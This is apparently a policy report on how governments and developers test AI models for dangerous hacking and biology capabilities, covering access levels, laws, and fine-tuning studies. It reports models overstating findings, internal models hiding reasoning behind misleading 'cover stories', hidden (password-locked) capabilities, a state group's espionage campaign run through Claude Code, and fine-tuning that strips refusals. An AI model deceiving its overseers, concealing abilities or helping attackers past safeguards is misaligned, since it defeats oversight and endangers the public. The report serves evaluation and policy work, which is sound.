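*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a very small budget can improve a hacking agent. The agent was a 32-billion-weight open model from Alibaba in an existing hacking scaffold. Tested on 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, it solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The researchers then allowed eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36, with no help from a human expert or a stronger model. The agent could make more or longer attempts, rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its own successes, or redesign its scaffold. The best result was more than 40% above the starting score, which implies a success rate of over 80%.

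The exercises were easy, the model is now old, and part of the gain comes from comparing many attempts with one. But $36 is less than 4% of the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, and a real attacker could add expertise, better tools and a stronger model.

The gains were largest where the attacker could restart from the same conditions, for example on a private copy of a program. A live network may lock accounts or block the intruder after a failed attempt, which makes retrying much less useful. Anyone estimating *A*(*T*) therefore has to specify the kind of target as well as the budget.

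Wei and colleagues also compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability, none of which let the agent rewrite its prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold. One of the seven was the UK and US institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which allowed ten attempts at each task. Rewriting the prompt worked better than repeating the task, so a score from repeated attempts alone can understate what an attacker would achieve. The researchers advise testers, at a minimum, to increase the number and length of attempts until they can show that scores have levelled off.

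Evidence from real attackers is thinner. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese state-sponsored built a hacking scaffold around Claude Code. The group used it against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The model also overstated its findings, so the operators had to check them. The group used a closed model with its safeguards in place. The report covers only what one company detected on its own service, and a group running an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no such record.

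On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. The accusation doesn't concern weapons or hacking, but if it is correct, well-organised groups can collect very large amounts of output from closed models despite the developers' controls, and testers should not assume that a capable attacker is limited to one ordinary account.

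### The case for state capacity

The argument that a government needs its own elicitation capacity has four premises:

- Release decisions depend on what a model cannot do.
- Weak elicitation gives false reassurance.
- Attackers have the model's whole life in which to improve their methods.
- Companies' own tests cannot settle the matter.

**Release decisions depend on what a model cannot do.** Major decisions about developing and releasing AI rest on risk assessments, as noted in Song, Xue and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which sets out research priorities discussed by more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. To approve a release with light safeguards, a decision-maker has to believe that the model cannot give attackers serious help. A low test score alone does not establish that upper bound on the model's capabilities.

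Decisions about misuse depend on what a particular attacker can elicit from a model, not on the model's absolute limit. Extra testing effort is therefore useful even if, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, testing can never establish an upper bound and so only raises the lower one. If the evaluators are better than the attacker at eliciting a capability, their failure is good evidence that the attacker will fail too. This inference also requires that success at the test task be necessary for success at the real one, because good elicitation on that task gives no protection if an attacker can cause the same harm by a route nobody tested.

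**Weak elicitation gives false reassurance.** Barnett and Thiergart say developers' safety plans implicitly assume that a model that does badly on test tasks is unlikely to be dangerous. On that assumption, the low first score in the Project Zero experiment would have suggested that the model was unlikely to be dangerous, but the model went on to solve every exercise.

Evaluators could instead run a low-effort test and add a large safety margin, but the margin is hard to choose. The gap in the Project Zero case was 95 points out of 100, while larger token budgets added less than half a point on some benchmarks in 2026. A margin wide enough for the worst case would class almost any model as dangerous, and one based on the average would miss the cases that matter most. To set a sensible margin, evaluators have to elicit at least some models thoroughly and measure how much the low-effort test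 missed. Song and colleagues make the related point that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

Margins are still necessary because testing today cannot cover methods that people will invent next year. A low-effort test with a generous margin may also be enough for a model far below any dangerous level, but it is a poor substitute for thorough testing when a model is near the level at which a decision would change.

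**Attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as a model is available.** A test before release lasts only days or weeks. After it ends, attackers can copy any scaffolds and training methods that others publish. The developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Safeguards are the best reason to think this premise exaggerates the danger. Someone who misuses a closed model has to get past refusals and filters, and may lose access when the developer notices. The developer can also strengthen its defences as new methods appear. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models, which suggests that safeguards can greatly increase the effort an attacker needs.

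Yet the institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, and the espionage group got a guarded model to do substantial work. Safeguards on a company's service offer no protection once an attacker has the weights. An estimate of what each attacker could reach should therefore account for safeguards without assuming that they reduce it to zero.

Safeguards also help make parity achievable. An evaluator who can fine-tune a reduced-safeguard version of a model may get more from it in a few weeks than an outsider could in a year. Barnett and Thiergart regard this unequal access as a way to justify a claim that elicitation for misuse was adequate. The evaluator has no such advantage with an open-weight model, and loses it with a closed one if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that developers' security was far from robust against determined states.

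**Governments cannot rely on companies' own tests alone.** Developers have an interest in the result, and the public evidence of their elicitation is uneven. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about recent models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and scaffolds. Google's hacking tests, for example, used 10 to 50 attempts. OpenAI's report did not specify which evaluations had used some of its methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry was "Not Mentioned". Those companies may still have done elicitation, but without a description a government has nothing to check.

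Governments have good reason to use developers' results as a starting point, because developers often know their models best and have more computing power and better access than any outsider. A government team may do the same work later and less well. But skill at getting useful work out of a model is not the same as knowledge of attackers, and intelligence agencies hold information about hostile states that companies don't have. Non-profits such as METR and private firms can also test models, so the need for independence alone doesn't justify a state body. The argument for a government's own capacity is therefore strongest where the attacker is another state or the test needs classified knowledge, and weaker where the attacker is an amateur.

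### Whether test scores overstate real harm

Even if all four premises are true, the tests could exaggerate the danger, because doing well on a test is easier than causing harm in the world. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

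This is a serious finding because models of that period did well on written biology tests. It suggests that practical skill was a bottleneck that chatbot advice did not remove. But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

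The trial is evidence about *A*(*T*) only for novices using models that are now more than a year old. It doesn't show what trained biologists, or novices with a 2026 model, would achieve. Its results are also hard to apply to hacking, where a model can carry out much of the attack itself and no one needs laboratory skills. A government can reasonably treat a high score in biology as only one part of a risk estimate, and should run trials with people where it can.

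### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets an explicit standard for matching attackers. It applies to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

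Developers that sign it agree to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and deception by the model. At a minimum, they have to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario and match the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have. The standard applies to the full assessment a company carries out before putting a model on the market, but not to the lighter tests it runs along the way.

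The Code also requires a safety margin. In the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, companies must account for possible under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. This comes close to requiring parity with an attacker, but the Code does not specify which attacker. Each company writes its own risk scenarios, so it largely decides whose elicitation it has to match. The Code also does not specify the size of the margin or a fixed period for the comparison.

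It does define one attacker class precisely, but for protecting models against theft. Companies have to consider outside groups comparable to about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. These groups have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This class is almost the same as RAND's criminal syndicate. The AI Office could ask companies to test against it too, which would give the elicitation standard a minimum that outsiders could check.

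### What company frameworks promise

Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies on how they will assess and control severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. The scores below come from a 2026 revision of the December 2025 review. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

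One criterion comes close to requiring parity with attackers. For full marks, a company has to justify why its elicitation would achieve at least as much as potential attackers could with their resources and methods, and give details such as the computing power it uses for fine-tuning. Two other criteria concern what attackers could achieve: whether the company allows for improvements after a test, and whether it monitors outside changes in risk, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of elicitation.

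| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Allows for later improvements | Monitors outside changes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
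| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

The companies did better on matching attackers than on most of the review's criteria, but five of the twelve scored zero. Even the leaders did much worse on the other two columns. OpenAI, for instance, scored 90% for the elicitation it described but zero for monitoring how the outside risk changes, so a company could match today's attackers and have no plan for noticing when they improve.

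These scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do, and depend on the reviewers' judgement. Meta, for example, scored 50% for matching attackers, yet the Future of Life Institute found no description of elicitation in what Meta had reported about Llama 4. Anthropic's scores may not describe its current commitments, because it published a third version of its policy in February 2026.

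Some of these promises now have legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company's framework promises little about elicitation, California also has little to enforce on that point. Outside testing is only a partial check, because none of the twelve companies committed to letting external evaluators report their findings without interference.

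## Access to closed models: safeguards, fine-tuning, weights and time

The developer of a closed model decides which elicitation methods an outside tester can use. Anyone with an account can write prompts and build a scaffold, but fine-tuning and work on the model's internal calculations usually require the developer's cooperation. Two equally skilled testers with the same budget can therefore get different results from the same model if the developer gives them different access.

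Security researchers call access "black-box" if a tester can only submit inputs and see outputs, and "white-box" if the tester can also work with everything inside the system, including the weights. "Grey-box" access lies between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale and treats testing time separately. The table below draws on both papers and runs from the least access to the most.

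| Access | Elicitation methods it adds | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Prompts, scaffolds, repeated attempts and long runs, within the service's limits | Whether a failure came from the model or from a safeguard |
| Reduced-safeguard version | The same methods, with fewer refusals and filters or none | Often the model's full reasoning, and what further training would bring out |
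| Visible reasoning and output probabilities | Diagnosis of failed runs, and precise measurement of rare successes | Abilities that no prompt brings out |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning if the service offers it | The weights and internal calculations |
| Work on the weights in a secure facility | Any training method, and direct changes to the internal calculations | Training data and the developer's own test results, unless it shares them |

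Papers use the colour labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as close to white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. A test report is clearer if it lists what the testers could do.

### What each level adds

Safeguards are best tested on the public service, because most attackers face the same ones. The service is poorly suited to measuring capability, because its safeguards interfere with the measurement and because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, usage limits may prevent a tester from making enough attempts for reliable statistics. It also becomes available only when the developer releases the model, which is too late to inform the release decision.

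*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice. That is a good reason to require such access, but a tester concerned with misuse also needs to know about behaviour that the developer has trained the model not to show.

A reduced-safeguard version addresses part of this problem. The developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" copy, which was never trained to refuse. The model may still refuse if only the filters are off. A helpful-only copy should refuse much less, but its weights differ from those of the released model, so testers should check that the two perform about equally well on harmless tasks. Either way, the result still depends on which prompts and scaffolds the testers think of.

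A public service may show only a summary of a model's written reasoning. The full text can help a tester tell whether the model lacked a fact, made a mistake or chose not to help, but it may be becoming less reliable as evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes advanced internal models that sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story".

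Output probabilities help with measurement. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives the correct one-token answer to a question with probability *p* = 2%. A tester who sees only the answers has to estimate *p* from *n* attempts, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model gives a particular answer 2% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and reducing the error to 0.2 points takes 4,900 attempts. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can read the 2% from a single query. For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This method works best for short answers known in advance. It's much less useful for a hacking task with hundreds of steps, because too many different routes lead to success, and for a model that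 reasons before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning it has just written.

When a tester fine-tunes through the developer's service, the tester uploads examples, the developer's computers train a private copy of the model on them, and the tester queries that copy. The experiments with password-locked models showed that this can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can partly substitute for a reduced-safeguard version. This may not work if the developer screens the uploads, which is why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

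Testers need more than permission to fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually depends on carefully chosen code and settings, which can take weeks or months of trials to find. A developer can save testers most of that time by sharing its own code and settings. Training on classified examples is also difficult for a government, because it would have to put them on a company's computers.

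Working directly with the weights removes most of the remaining technical limits. Testers can choose what the training rewards, and they can read and alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which helps them find effective prompts much faster. The developer can host this work on its own premises or install the model in a government facility.

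Testers still lack information. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds that a developer could share: the contents of the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, its own test results, and details of its safeguards. Sharing even a little of this can help. OpenAI, for example, once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. A full report would also have let METR compare the two sets of methods.

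Much of Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access concerns bias, explanations of decisions and unexpected failures, and some of their strongest examples come from image-recognition models. Among methods for bringing out hidden capabilities, fine-tuning has the best experimental evidence. A government that can negotiate only one thing beyond a version of the model with reduced safeguards should probably ask for unfiltered fine-tuning. But to match an attacker who has stolen the weights, it needs to be able to do anything with them that the attacker could.

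### What agreements and laws provide

In the United States, access began with agreements, and no statute requires it. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

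NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the best public evidence of how deep this access goes. It states that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. NIST later removed the announcement without explanation, according to CIO Dive, but Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) had reported the same points about safeguards and classified testing. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions fine-tuning or work on the weights.

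Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second route. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, and it rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. It does not specify a level of access, so a developer could comply by offering only black-box access. It concerns only cyber capabilities, whereas the centre's agreements cover national security risks more broadly.

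The end of the 30 days is also poorly defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order sets no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that it covers only closed models and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

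The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the government has leverage through contracts, research funding and export controls. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such pressure may persuade a company to cooperate, but none of these reports shows that it has produced fine-tuning rights or more time.

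**United Kingdom.** UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but none had passed by December 2026. A developer can therefore refuse the institute access or limit what the institute may do. US policy could also affect the institute's access, because many leading closed models are American. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

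**European Union.** The EU has the strongest legal power of the three. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

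This power is mainly for investigations rather than routine testing before every release. The article does not mention fine-tuning or weights, though "technical means" is broad enough that the office could argue it covers either.

The EU's Code of Practice separately asks the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues suggest defining "appropriate" more precisely with three levels. A minor update would require only black-box access and basic information. A significant jump in capability would require grey-box access, and an exceptional jump, or a release decision that depends on the test, would require white-box access. In practice, evaluators have had far less than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a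 week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### Planning a 30-day test

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the US window is about as long as the Code's minimum. Suppose a government team has 30 days to test one closed model's hacking ability. The developer supplies a reduced-safeguard version on the first day, offers fine-tuning through its service and shares its training settings. The durations below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-offs, and they are in calendar days because computers also run at weekends.

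| Work | Full programme | 30-day plan | What the plan drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, including reproducing the developer's scores | 4 days | Days 1–3 | Some checks |
| Prompts and scaffold | 10 days | Days 4–9 | A second scaffold design |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14 days | Days 10–16 | All but one or two training runs |
| Reinforcement learning | 21 days | None | All of it |
| Long runs | 14 days | Days 17–23 | A second simulated network |
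| Analysis | 10 days | Days 24–28 | Repeats of faulty tests |
| Report and developer's comments | 3 days | Days 29–30 | A second round of comments |
| **Total** | **76 days** | **30 days** | |

The long runs use up time quickly. The team wants to compare the model in a basic scaffold, the model in the best scaffold, and the fine-tuned model in the best scaffold. Ten attempts at each makes 30 runs, each using 100 million tokens. If the service processes 1,000 tokens a second for each run, one run takes about 28 hours. All 30 would take almost seven days if run five at a time, but nearly 35 days if run one at a time, so this part of the test may be possible only if the developer allows several runs at once.

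Even then, the results would be imprecise. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The team could detect a very large gain from fine-tuning but would probably miss a moderate one.

A larger team could save some time by preparing the fine-tuning examples while colleagues build the scaffold, but the final runs can't begin until both are finished, and the analysis has to wait for the runs. Teams can save more time by writing the tasks and developing the scaffold and training examples on an earlier model before the new one arrives. Some of that work will need redoing, since methods transfer imperfectly between models. The developer may also change the model partway through. If a new version arrives on day 17, the team must either repeat the fine-tuning or report on a version that won't be released.

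Teams drop reinforcement learning first because it takes the longest and is the most likely to fail on a new model. This is a serious omission for a team worried about a state service with stolen weights, which could spend months on reinforcement learning. The team should state the omission in its report and widen its margin for missed capability. It can also do the work after release, since the US agreements allow continued assessment. The results would come too late to inform the release decision, but they may lead to stronger safeguards.

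With only a week of access, the long runs alone would take up all of the time.

### Developers' objections

The gravest objection to giving testers the weights is that they could be stolen, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards. But most elicitation does not require the developer to hand over a copy. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let testers run analyses on the developer's own computers. In one design, testers develop their methods on a mock model, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one. Testers who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

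These arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. Some combinations of internal data may allow a tester to reconstruct weights, and output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only copy to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of everything testers do. These measures are probably an adequate answer to the theft objection for queries and fine-tuning on the developer's computers.

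The objection is stronger when a government wants its own copy of the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details concentrated in federal systems could become a target. But a government may need a copy for the tests where it has the most to add, because an agency will not want to put secret exploits on a company's computers. The storage and logging rules that Axios reported would help in such cases, as would requiring the agency to delete the copy after the test.

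Trade secrets are another concern, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. They admit that a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on outsiders without legal support. US law provides this support for federal staff by making it a crime for them to disclose, without authorisation, trade secrets they learned through their work. The law may not prevent a former official from using general know-how in a later job at a competitor.

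Some developers have questioned whether deeper access is useful. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. For capability testing, the password-locked models are good evidence against relying on inputs and outputs alone. Developers may also benefit from deeper access, because it can show that an alarming result was a false positive.

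Delay is the objection that has most clearly changed policy. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed a review of up to 90 days, long enough for the full 76-day programme above. Technology executives and some of President Trump's advisers said this was too long, and Trump declined to sign the draft on 21 May. According to CIO Dive, the shorter review was the only significant change in the version he signed twelve days later. Delay harms the public as well as the company, because defenders have to wait for a model that could help them find and repair flaws.

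Earlier access would ease the conflict. Testers who receive a version while the developer is still finishing the model can prepare on it and use the last weeks to check what has changed. This takes up the developer's staff time, and an early version may be a poor guide to the final one, which is presumably why officials asked companies for models close to release. But a tester who sees nothing until then has to do everything in the final month. A long review would be hard to justify for every minor update but much easier to justify for a large jump in capability, where most of the effort would go under Charnock and colleagues' levels.

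### Models used only inside a company

A review tied to release does not cover a model that the developer never plans to release. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In one public example of what such models can do, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

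Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by outside customers, but the model could still be stolen, be misused by an employee, or cause harm itself. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The likely attackers are also more capable than ordinary users, because they would have to be insiders or able to steal the weights. To match them, government testers would need to fine-tune the model and possibly work on its weights. The public descriptions of the US agreements mention neither.

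Existing arrangements cover these models only partly. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the government whether a model under development counts as "covered", but its access period counts back from a planned release, so it never begins if the company doesn't plan one. The centre's agreements are more flexible, as its tests of unreleased models show, though NIST did not say whether the developers intended to release those models later. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement does not give the state access to the models.

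It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, would also exempt some purely internal uses, but says models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A company that uses a model every day to write its code and run its research is doing much more than prototyping, and the AI Office could reasonably argue that the act applies.

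Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products built on them for science or business. The US framework is still secret, so it is impossible to tell whether this would count as a release under it.

A better trigger for testing would be the start of substantial internal use, for example when a developer first gives a model to a large share of its staff or lets it act on important internal systems. Developers would object that they produce too many experimental versions to test each one, but a threshold based on capability and breadth of use would exclude most of them. The government would also need to retest periodically, because a developer may keep training an internal model while staff use it and may never produce a final version. In the United States, this testing would still require the company's consent.

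## Open-weight models and the skill to modify them

A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent and with no usage limits or deadline, but attackers get the same access on the same day.

The safeguards on a developer's service don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Release is also permanent, so a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can do little more than publish a warning.

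Open weights also let organisations run a model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Because the weights stay the same, testers can repeat a test a year later with better methods and know that any improvement came from elicitation.

Since the evaluator has no advantage in access, it has to match the attacker's skill, hardware and data.

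### The skills an evaluator needs

The first skill is running the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Nvidia's H200, a chip that the US centre has used for such tests, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 12 H200s (1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1). A standard server holds eight, so engineers have to split the model across at least two servers and keep the chips exchanging results for every token. K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which saves calculation by using only some of its weights for each token, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

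When the US centre, then called CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, it ran a lower-precision version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that staff checked for errors by reproducing Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. They also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Training takes far more memory. A common way to train every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, or roughly 45 terabytes for K3, which is the memory of about 320 H200s. Testers can avoid most of this by training a small set of added weights instead, though this may elicit less of the model's capability.

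Reinforcement learning involves both running the model and training it. One group of chips runs the model to produce thousands of attempts, a checker scores them, and another group updates the weights and sends the updated weights to the first group. If the two groups calculate the model's probabilities slightly differently, training can become unstable. Probably few people outside the large developers have done this with a model of K3's size.

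Someone also has to build the tasks. Each hacking task needs an isolated computer with a vulnerable program on it and suitable tools, and it must have no shortcut to the answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used 264 such tasks to train OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model could browse the web, so they first had to find and block the sites that carried solutions.

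Biology depends more on specialists, because a computer can't check most of the answers by running them. For one test in the same study, biologists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and added faults for the model to diagnose. The researchers kept 52 and had 12 independent specialists attempt the questions to compare the model with people.

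Finally, the evaluator may need hazardous data, such as software flaws unknown to the software's maker or unpublished work on pathogens. Wallace and colleagues' exercises included no real flaws of that kind. A civilian institute may not be allowed to hold such material. An intelligence agency may already have it, and can train an open-weight model on it in its own building without showing the data to a company.

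### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

The gpt-oss study was meant to find out, before the model's release, how dangerous an attacker could make it. The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker with good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch. The budget is at least as large as that of the criminal syndicate RAND describes, but the researchers used OpenAI's own training software, which few syndicates would have.

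They first trained a version that almost never refused, with little loss of ability. They then trained the model further in two areas, using specialist data and web-browsing practice for biology and the exercises for hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the training improved scores substantially on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. In four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

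The training improved hacking ability very little. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, possibly by chance. No version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated networks without hints, and neither did o3. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but gained no more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

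They gave several explanations. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. This is rare public evidence on how much a narrow extra round of reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already had a great deal of it, and in this case it added almost nothing to the model's hacking ability.

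That result may not hold for other models or other testers. The training data was small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody trained the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An agency with real undisclosed flaws to train on might do better.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers also judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. They had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison exaggerated gpt-oss's advance over them, which strengthens this second conclusion.

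The company was judging its own product, but a government with the right staff can repeat the work because the weights are published. The reliance on comparison is a more serious weakness. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could raise the risk from open-weight models to a high level without any single release looking alarming.

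### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so fine-tuning can bring it back. Filtering the original training data is meant to keep the model from learning it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Several of the researchers worked at UK AISI, so at least one government body has people who can do this work on a small scale.

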